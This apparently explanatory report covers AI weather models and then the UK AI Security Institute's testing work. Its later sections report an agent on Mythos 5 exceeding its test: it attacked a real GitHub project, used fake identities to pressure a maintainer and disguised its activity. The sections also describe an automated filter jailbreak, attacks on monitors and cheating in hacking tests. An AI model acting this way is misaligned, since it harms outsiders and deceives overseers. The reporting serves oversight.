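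The early networks also produced forecasts that were too smooth, as Lang and Magnusson (2025) describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, because they were trained to minimize squared error. If a town has equal chances of no rain and 10 millimeters, a forecast of 5 millimeters has an average squared error of 25, while a forecast of either real possibility has an average of 50. The network therefore learns to predict 5 millimeters, even though neither outcome is 5 millimeters. Over ten days, this blurs storms until they are too weak and too broad.

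Google DeepMind addressed the problem in *GenCast* (2023). GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into one plausible version of the weather 12 hours later, so each run gives a different future. A set of such runs is an ensemble. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and lower is better:

CRPS = average |forecast − outcome| − ½ × average |forecast A − forecast B|

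The second average covers every pairing of forecasts in the ensemble, including each forecast with itself.

Suppose two forecasts give 10°C and 14°C and the temperature turns out to be 12°C. Both forecasts miss by 2 degrees, so the first term is 2. The four pairings differ by 0, 4, 4 and 0 degrees, which average 2. The second term is half that average, or 1, and subtracting it from the first gives a score of 1. Two identical forecasts of 10°C would score 2. The score therefore rewards an ensemble for a spread of forecasts, but only when the outcome is actually uncertain.

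GenCast learned from about 40 years of ERA5, and Google compared it with ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. When started from ERA5's single best estimate, GenCast beat ENS on 97% of CRPS targets and on 96% of targets for the error of the ensemble's average, but its forecasts were too similar to one another. Google's standard version avoided this by starting from several slightly different estimates, which ECMWF makes to represent its uncertainty about the current weather. GenCast also had a coarser grid than ENS and forecast in 12-hour steps, which are too long to follow a thunderstorm.

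### Google's WeatherNext models in 2026

Google released WeatherNext 3 on September 3, 2026, and uses it in Search, Maps and its Gemini assistant, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). The model makes a new 15-day ensemble of 64 forecasts every hour. It uses a grid of 0.1 degrees, about 11 kilometers, for conditions near the ground, the same resolution as ENS. Its predecessors had a coarser grid and could start a new forecast only every six hours.

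*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on weather from 2024, the new model's upper-air forecasts were about 5% better than WeatherNext 2's, equivalent to forecasting six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Physics-based forecasting has traditionally gained about a day per decade, so a six-hour gain would have taken two and a half years, while Google made it in little more than one. At weather stations left out of the training data, the new model's short-range temperature forecasts scored up to 40% better than those from ENS.

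Some individual forecasts still show faint hexagons, left by the network's internal grid, and temperatures can jump at the boundary between six-hour steps. The hexagons are still visible in the ensemble's average, but less so in its median, and the jumps largely disappear from the median outside Antarctica. The ensemble is also somewhat overconfident about hurricanes. Google withheld one of the solar radiation outputs because it was much worse than expected.

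Networks trained only on reanalysis had been weak at forecasting hurricanes, because ERA5's cells are too large to resolve a storm's core. Google's researchers added a public archive of past cyclones to the training data. Rasp and colleagues, citing a review by the US National Hurricane Center, report that the resulting model set a new standard for cyclone forecasts in the 2025 hurricane season. Google DeepMind wrote in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that the model can give an extra day of warning, and announced that it was making the model open source.

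### The public forecasters' own networks

ECMWF responded by building its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's more recent estimates. ECMWF published that version's forecasts for anyone to use. The system became operational on February 25, 2025, alongside the physics model. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and said that a forecast used about 1,000 times less energy. However, its grid cells were 28 kilometers across, compared with 9 for the physics model.

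The energy figure covers only the forecast. AIFS starts from the same 4D-Var estimate as the physics model, and ECMWF must still produce that estimate. If assimilation takes 40% of the daily computing, even a forecast that needed no computing would cut the total by at most 60%. ECMWF also still runs the physics model, so for now it uses energy on both models.

An ensemble version of AIFS with 51 forecasts followed on July 1, 2025. Training it with a form of CRPS instead of squared error keeps its forecasts sharp. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) had already found that this approach beat the 9-kilometer physics ensemble for most variables. ECMWF upgraded the ensemble in May 2026, and Google compared WeatherNext 3 with the upgraded version. Over six weeks that summer, Google's model was about 10% better in the upper air during the first week of the forecast. ECMWF, a public body, had built a competitive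 network within about two years of GraphCast, but Google was ahead again by the autumn of 2026.

NOAA built its AI weather model, AIGFS, by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, according to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on new data, in this case NOAA's own estimates of the atmosphere. NOAA put AIGFS into operation on December 17, 2025, along with an ensemble version. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that a single AIGFS forecast uses up to 99.7% less computing than NOAA's physics model. The ensemble needs 9% of the computing of its physics-based equivalent and stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer, according to Unofficial Networks (2025).

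WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that AIGFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the physics model but their strength worse. That is a serious fault in a country exposed to hurricanes, and a good reason to keep the physics model running. Another reason is that NOAA combines its AI and physics ensembles into a hybrid, which consistently beat both in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The two kinds of model make different errors, so some of them cancel out when the forecasts are combined.

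NOAA's choice means that Google and public weather agencies now depend on each other. Google trained its network on Europe's public data, and the American government then built on that network. Google can't take back a model that NOAA already has. But if NOAA wants a better model to start from in a few years, it will have to train one itself or hope that somebody publishes one.

On October 1, 2025, ECMWF also placed its whole catalogue of real-time forecast data under an open license that permits commercial use. This completed Europe's long move away from charging for weather data, although customers still pay for fast bulk delivery. ECMWF had once sold licenses for much of this data, so it gave up income, and some of the companies that benefit compete with its forecasts.

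### Which systems still start from public estimates

At 2 p.m. UTC, the newest ECMWF estimate available to WeatherNext 3 describes the atmosphere at 6 a.m. The model starts from ECMWF's short forecast for 8 a.m. and adds hourly satellite images up to 1 p.m. The images make its forecast more current, particularly for rain, but they don't replace the estimate.

Companies that rely on ECMWF's physics model also have to adapt when ECMWF changes it. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced a new version, which changed the estimates slightly. Google trained its production network on data up to the end of June and added ECMWF's experimental output from January onward to include more data from the new version.

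Companies and public researchers are now trying to replace assimilation itself. HealDA, by researchers from the chipmaker NVIDIA, NOAA and the nonprofit MITRE, turns a day of observations into a global estimate in less than a second on one chip. ECMWF's ensemble of estimates takes about an hour on some 1,800 computing nodes. In the upper air, HealDA's estimates differ from ERA5 by about twice as much as ECMWF's starting conditions do. Forecast errors roughly double each day, so doubling the starting error should reduce how far ahead a forecast is useful by about a day, and Gupta and colleagues found a slightly smaller loss. HealDA was trained on ERA5, so it still depends on public training data even though it no longer needs a public estimate each day.

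WindBorne, the balloon company, has gone furthest in collecting its own observations. It keeps roughly 400 balloons in the air from 15 launch sites, according to ChatAI's *AI Weather Startup WindBorne Claims It Can Outpredict the World’s Leading Forecaster*. WindBorne tested its learned assimilation by running the same forecast network from ECMWF's current estimate and from a six-hour-old ECMWF estimate that WindBorne had updated with observations. At 12 hours, the forecast from the updated estimate had a 3.5% lower error on a standard measure of pressure patterns about 5.5 kilometers up. This is an impressive improvement on one round of ECMWF's work, but WindBorne's estimate inherited all the earlier rounds.

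According to WindBorne's *WeatherMesh 6*, the company's newer system of that name assimilates observations without waiting for outside estimates. It still uses government satellites and public weather stations. Kai Marshland, WindBorne's chief product officer, has said that its five-day forecasts are as accurate as traditional one-day forecasts, particularly for surface temperature. Surface temperature is the most favorable case for a neural network, because a physics model predicts an average for a whole grid cell, while a network trained on station readings learns the local patterns of each hillside and valley. Weather services have used statistics to correct for those patterns for decades, so a comparison with an uncorrected physics forecast would exaggerate WindBorne's advantage.

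Two systems learn from observations alone. One, ECMWF's GraphDOP, takes 12 hours of measurements and predicts the instruments' next readings, without using reanalysis at any stage. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares its forecasts for June 2022 with those of the physics model. GraphDOP's temperature forecasts near the ground began with an error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics model, and stayed more accurate until the fourth day. In the upper air outside the tropics, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which GraphDOP fell behind. GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter. By November 2026, ECMWF was running forecasts of this kind in real time (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

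The other is ObsCast, from Microsoft, which forecasts a single region only 18 hours ahead. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) present it in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*. One network learns to fill in a complete map from scattered stations, satellites and radar, and a second learns to predict the next maps. Over the United States, ObsCast generally beat NOAA's best short-range model near the ground, though it was slightly worse for temperature beyond 14 hours. Its forecasts along the Canadian border became poor in the later hours because it had too little information about weather arriving from outside its region. A conventional regional model gets that information from a global one.

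| System | Developer | Main training data | Starting point for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, GenCast | Google | ERA5 | Public estimate |
| WeatherNext 3 | Google | ERA5, ECMWF estimates, satellites, stations | ECMWF estimate and newer satellite images |
| AIFS | ECMWF | ERA5, ECMWF estimates | ECMWF estimate |
| HealDA, with a forecast network | NVIDIA, NOAA, MITRE | ERA5 | Observations |
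| GraphDOP | ECMWF | Observations | Observations |
| ObsCast | Microsoft | Observations | Observations, one region only |

### Could a company do without the public chain?

A company can already forecast the next few hours over the United States or Europe without public forecast models or reanalysis. A global forecast a week ahead would still be less accurate in the upper air without them. That gap may not last, because most of the remaining improvement would come from a better estimate of the atmosphere's starting conditions. Boucher and colleagues cite the meteorologist George Craig's estimate that better models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting conditions by four or five. Companies and ECMWF therefore both have good reason to work on assimilation.

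ERA5 may also become easier to replace. ECMWF researchers used a neural network that relies only on observations to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 in a single working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. The reconstruction had grid cells about 112 kilometers across, made dry regions too humid and underestimated the strength of hurricanes. ECMWF still regards conventional reanalysis as the foundation for training AI. It is producing a successor to ERA5, called ERA6, and expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onward, toward the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

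The observations are much harder to do without. ObsCast and GraphDOP avoid physics models, but they depend on satellites, radar, balloons and ground stations that governments mostly own or pay for, and on international agreements that make countries share the results. Instruments also drift, and *Behind every forecast* (Snell, 2026) describes how ECMWF monitors millions of observations for such faults and works with other countries to fix them. A private company could buy or launch part of this system, as WindBorne has, but none has come close to replacing all of it, and none has much reason to while the public version is free.

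Public forecasters' predictions have become cheap to copy, and few customers know about the expensive work behind them. A government looking for savings could mistake a company's success for evidence that it no longer needs the public system the company relies on.

### Who scores the forecasts

Forecasters have an advantage in settling such disputes because they can check forecasts against the weather that follows, though they still have to agree on how to measure it. The most widely used shared benchmark is WeatherBench 2, which supplies common data, scoring code and published results for both neural networks and physics models. Researchers at Google led the work, and its first author, Stephan Rasp, is also the first author of the WeatherNext 3 paper. The data and code are open, so anyone can check the results, but a company built the main benchmark, and its own models do well on it. WeatherBench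 2 relies on ERA5 as its main record of past weather.

The choice of record to score forecasts against matters a great deal. Gupta and colleagues found that small changes in the scoring can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, and physics-based forecasting takes a decade to gain a day. Evaluators often score each model against its own developer's estimate of the atmosphere. A smoother estimate has fewer sharp features to get wrong, so the model scored against it gets a better score. According to Gupta and colleagues, this usually benefits the AI model.

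Google's comparison of WeatherNext 3 with AIFS had a related problem, because the two models' reference estimates came from the same ECMWF data but were interpolated differently. Rasp and colleagues acknowledged that this accounted for part of WeatherNext 3's lead near the ground. After they allowed for it, their model still outperformed AIFS on most variables and lead times. They also scored both models at weather stations excluded from WeatherNext 3's training data, which is a fairer test because neither Google nor ECMWF can smooth the thermometer readings. However, stations are unevenly distributed, with many in Europe and North America and few in the Andes, the Himalayas and Antarctica.

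Public bodies keep several of the records used to compare forecasts. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) reports that ECMWF helps run a shared archive of ensemble forecasts from the world's main centers, which researchers have used for 20 years to compare them. The National Hurricane Center publishes an annual review of forecast errors, including its own, and Google bases its claim to have led the 2025 season on that review. ECMWF also runs AI Weather Quest, a public competition that works as a held-back test because teams submit forecasts for the coming weeks before anyone knows the outcome. WindBorne, a competitor of ECMWF, entered a neural network that started from ECMWF's estimates and that the company had checked against ERA5, ECMWF's record of past weather.

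## The UK AI Security Institute

Weather services own most of the satellites, balloons and ground stations that private forecasters rely on, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) owns nothing comparable. Companies own the models it studies and decide when it can see them, so its standing depends on its staff and tests. AISI has more resources than any other public institute, so if it can't produce something the companies lack, the smaller institutes will struggle to do so.

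### Money, staff and computing

In June 2023 the British science department employed one AI researcher, according to AISI. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30. AISI now reports over 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. The 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't give the period the money covers. Spread over three years, the £120 million would raise the annual budget by about 60%. The sum is roughly a quarter of the £500 million that the Budget put into testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services.

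AISI's budget is generous for a public research body but tiny compared with a leading lab's spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about 80 times AISI's annual budget, and the labs have grown a great deal since. Most of that money went to training and running models, so the ratio overstates the gap in testing. According to the government's Budget, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, three times what AISI spends in a year, though credits cost the companies less than their face value.

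Pay is a harder problem than the total budget. In 2025, AISI's job advertisements offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $190,000), made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. Some of Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers in San Francisco that year started at $315,000, before shares. Mandatory open competition and security checks also slow AISI's hiring.

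It has nevertheless attracted people who could earn more elsewhere. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who have built frontier models know how to get a model to perform at its best in a test. They may also be judging the work of former colleagues, and some will want to return to AI companies.

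Less is public about how many AISI staff move to AI companies. Civil service rules can delay or restrict an official's move to a company they have dealt with. In the best-known recent case, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who wasn't on AISI's staff, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

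AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI computers, part of a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It can use them to run models that anyone can download, or to train small models for experiments. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on servers they control, so more public computing power would not give AISI earlier access to those models.

### Inspect and the Trends Report

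AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, the free testing software it released in 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a rule for scoring the result. For a hacking puzzle, the procedure might let the model type a command, read the computer's response and try again until it finds a password or runs out of tokens. The scoring rule then checks the password. To compare models fairly, a tester can swap in another company's model and leave everything else unchanged.

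Inspect also records every message and command, so a second person can check how the model got its answer. This can help reveal cheating, since a model that finds the password in a file the testers left behind gets the same score as one that breaks in. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It has since released Transect, which helps people follow these long records, and optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing where the result is still uncertain.

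The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined two years of AISI's results. It compared models with human experts, including PhD-level scientists writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. To assess autonomy, AISI tracked the skills a model would need before it became dangerous, its performance on simplified AI research, and its ability to copy itself to other computers in a simplified setting. Models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in late 2025.

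The companies publish many scores, but each chooses its own tests and changes them between models. A single tester measuring every company's models for two years can show a trend that no company's results would. But fixed tests become less useful as models improve. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the length of hacking tasks a model could finish alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend.

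### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI measures how far these models lag behind closed ones by matching an open model with closed models that have similar scores on hacking tests. The lag is the time between their release dates.

Through most of 2025, open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The two ranges overlap, so some of the narrowing could be noise. The gap is also measured from public release, and a company may have used a model internally for months before that. In a joint test with the US centre, also in July, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

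A government can use this number, unlike an individual score, to estimate how long it has to prepare. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, officials have perhaps half a year before a similar model is available without effective protections. A developer could make the same calculation, but it has an interest in the result because it sells one of the models being compared.

### Attacks on safeguards

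Much of AISI's safeguard work consists of finding ways to defeat companies' safeguards and reporting them to the companies. In February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for getting past the filters that companies place around their models. The attacker learns only whether the filter blocked a message, so most random changes to an attack appear to do nothing, because the filter blocks both versions. The method therefore starts with easier versions of the forbidden request and works up to the real one. At each stage it concentrates on borderline messages, where a slight improvement in the attack changes whether the filter blocks them.

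The resulting attacks worked on the best-defended systems and, once found, on many different requests. But finding them takes many blocked messages, so a company that watches for patterns across an account can catch the attacker even if it can't recognize any single message as an attack. Companies can use this advice, which came from an institute with no product to defend.

Companies acknowledge some of this work in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In its July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI credited AISI with finding seven universal attacks, which work across many harmful requests. During 2026, AISI extended this work beyond customer-facing filters. It tested whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research, and attacked the monitoring systems that companies use to watch their own AI agents. For the second project, the companies had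 to show part of their internal defences to an outsider.

### An experiment on persuasion

AISI has also studied how persuasive language models are on political issues, which automated tests can't measure. Its researchers and academic colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. The researchers varied the size of the model, the extra training it received and the instructions it followed. They also checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims the models made. The journal *Science* published the results in December 2025.

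Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making the model larger or telling it more about the user had less effect. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Participants were paid to hold the conversation, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would choose to have one. Still, a company has little commercial reason to run an experiment of this size on its rivals' models, and a strong incentive to withhold unflattering results about its own.

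### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an older one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The models had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.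 The maintainer refused the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August.

A review of every run found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The runs affected one another, so these results can't be read as failure rates of 21% and 3%. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used them.

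AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. It also accepted part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though in others the agent had what it needed and went outside the task anyway. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough. Its staff found the problem through general network monitoring because they were not monitoring the test itself. AISI couldn't determine how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise, so the case is better evidence of such a model's capabilities than of its intentions.

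In a 35-page technical report, a government body lists its own mistakes. It therefore seems unlikely that the affair was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, a possibility some commentators raised, as Pinsent Masons reported.

AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. It began building finer controls on what test machines can reach, a monitoring system that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also began auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review the incident. On 1 October it reported on the security changes made so far and the work remaining. On 12 October the government confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national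 defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A separate interruption, during which American developers withheld new models from AISI, had also ended by then.

An institute that only republished company results would have avoided all of this. Independent testers have to handle a more dangerous version of the model than customers get, and give it enough freedom for its abilities to be measured. Every restriction that protects the public also makes the test less like a real attack. Testers also have to build the controls, watch the runs and apologize to the people affected when the controls fail, and this work will grow as models improve. Money alone doesn't solve the problem. That same July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

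By 28 September, AISI had tested OpenAI's models in simulations of the kind of attack seen in the incident, and reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors.

### Zero Energy, a test that lasted one use

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates a company network that follows many good security practices. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak path deliberately planted for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, all with their safeguards against hacking turned off.

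| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 74% or higher. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it excludes unfinished runs. The models were tested without the safeguards that public users encounter.

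Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". At the median prices, all 23 successful runs would have cost about $7,000. Computing is a minor expense for this kind of test compared with the months of skilled work needed to build a range. Once every new model solves a range, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which models are stronger. Even a well-funded institute can fall behind, because a good test takes longer to build than new models take to make it obsolete.

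AISI's reliance on SpecterOps raises another question about independence. The company has had access to OpenAI's advanced security models since April 2026 and joined OpenAI's partner programme for cyber defence in June (SpecterOps, 2026). It also sells ready-made ranges for testing AI, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* displays AISI's thanks. Nothing suggests that SpecterOps passed anything about Zero Energy to OpenAI, and few companies have the skills for the job. But outside readers have to trust that it keeps its work for AISI separate from its dealings with OpenAI, and AISI exists partly to spare them from relying on that kind of trust.

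AISI had only four days, from 10 to 13 November, to test GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. It used its own test and added evidence that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI launched the model later that month and rated its hacking ability "Critical", a threshold in the company's own safety policy. AISI said its results supported that rating, but did not publish them until 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

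### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July. The next day Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs. In one, the directors concluded that, without a change of course, AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to supervise and control it. They added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. The government published the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), that afternoon.

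This is strong evidence of AISI's influence. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

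The letter wasn't the only cause. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. He told the MPs that his intervention came from conversations with the labs and other leaders as well as from AISI, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A cyberattack had also just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. It is impossible to say how much the letter added, though Burnham chose to quote AISI rather than a company in Parliament.

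The evidence for the letter's claims varies. AISI can use its own results, from the Trends Report to Zero Energy, to support the statement that capabilities are advancing rapidly. It also has direct evidence for the warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI's testers had repeatedly broken through safeguards, and an agent under AISI's supervision had tried to deceive a stranger.

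The letter also says that companies are using AI to build their next models and that evidence shows this is speeding up development. AISI depends much more on the companies for evidence of this. Its tests can show that a model performs well on a research task, but not how much faster a lab works as a result, because only the lab has the records. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, raised those redactions with Burnham at the hearing, and Burnham replied by describing his conversations with the labs.

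On the point that alarmed people most, the government relied heavily on what companies had told it or allowed an evaluator to publish. The claim may still be true, and a company facing regulation has reasons to play it down as well as to exaggerate it. AISI called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could build better AI without people, but some public coverage was less cautious. The Straits Times attributed to AISI the statement that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", although those are Burnham's own words in the transcript.

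The letter had some precedent in April, when the government wrote to business leaders about the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Its announcement cited AISI's analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In both cases AISI persuaded ministers to warn people. There is less evidence that it can stop a company from acting. Burnham asked the labs to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but they can decline.

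### Does voluntary testing amount to an endorsement?

Critics worry that a company gets the credit for government testing without accepting any obligation. The company decides whether AISI sees a model and for how long, then tells customers that a respected public institute examined it. Few customers will ask which version AISI tested, or whether the company fixed the problems AISI found. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when public and company assessments differ. Its list of ten gaps in Britain's rules includes the lack of legal powers over access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

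AISI's working relationships with AI companies make the worry more serious. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it runs a £27 million alignment research fund whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon. Such partnerships give it access and expertise that it couldn't buy and that it could lose if it publishes a finding a partner dislikes.

AISI answers that it doesn't certify models as safe, a role the UK government ruled out when it founded the institute. Its conduct is a better defence than this disclaimer. It has named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in an embarrassing incident report, published attacks on the best-defended systems and reported that a new OpenAI model behaved worse than earlier ones. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it endorsed the company's judgement that the model was dangerous.

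That record answers the criticism that AISI goes easy on the companies, but not the criticism that they benefit anyway. A headline that warns security officials that a model "blew through" Britain's hardest hacking test also advertises the model to customers looking for the most capable one, and a disclaimer on AISI's website won't change how those customers read it. This criticism is strongest when a company mentions AISI's involvement but outsiders can't see the results. It is weakest when AISI publishes the design, the numbers and the state of the safeguards, because readers can then see what it did and didn't examine.

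Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. In July 2026, a Commons committee studying AI and the workforce asked to meet the institute. AISI did not confirm the request until September, when it offered a date during the parliamentary recess, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament.

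## The 2026 US request to withhold new models from the UK institute

AISI gets most of the frontier models it tests from American companies. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Britain had no legal right to the models. It regained access in October, after a minister lobbied Washington.

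### How AISI lost access and got it back

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to NewsTimes' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that hackers would misuse them. It lifted the order less than three weeks later. In return, Anthropic agreed to add safeguards and work more closely with the government on future releases, according to teiss' *Anthropic reversal signals AI security balancing act*. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

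Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but released its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving the institute access. The Financial Times reported this on 9 September and said that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic released the model three weeks before the White House's request became public.

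Anthropic did not explain the decision, but its announcement strongly hints at US government involvement. It described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to include foreign partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Another possible reason is the July incident, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test. Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations afterwards (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). But the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get Mythos 5.1, so pressure from Washington is the better explanation. The date of the White House's request isn't public, however, and the request may have come after the launch.

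Politico reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment.

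The official's claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its release on 3 September. The Cabinet Office pointed this out when City AM asked about Mythos 5.1 for *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released, rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Either American agencies had already finished their work on Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

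Press accounts also differ on which models AISI missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Kelly also counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic had withheld.

The American argument has some force. A model that can find unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, so it makes sense to fix government systems before more people get access. The July incident had also shown that a test at AISI could go wrong. But the argument hardly applies to a model like Opus 5.5 once it is on public sale. The request also had no published deadline, so a slow American review could leave AISI no time to test a model before its launch.

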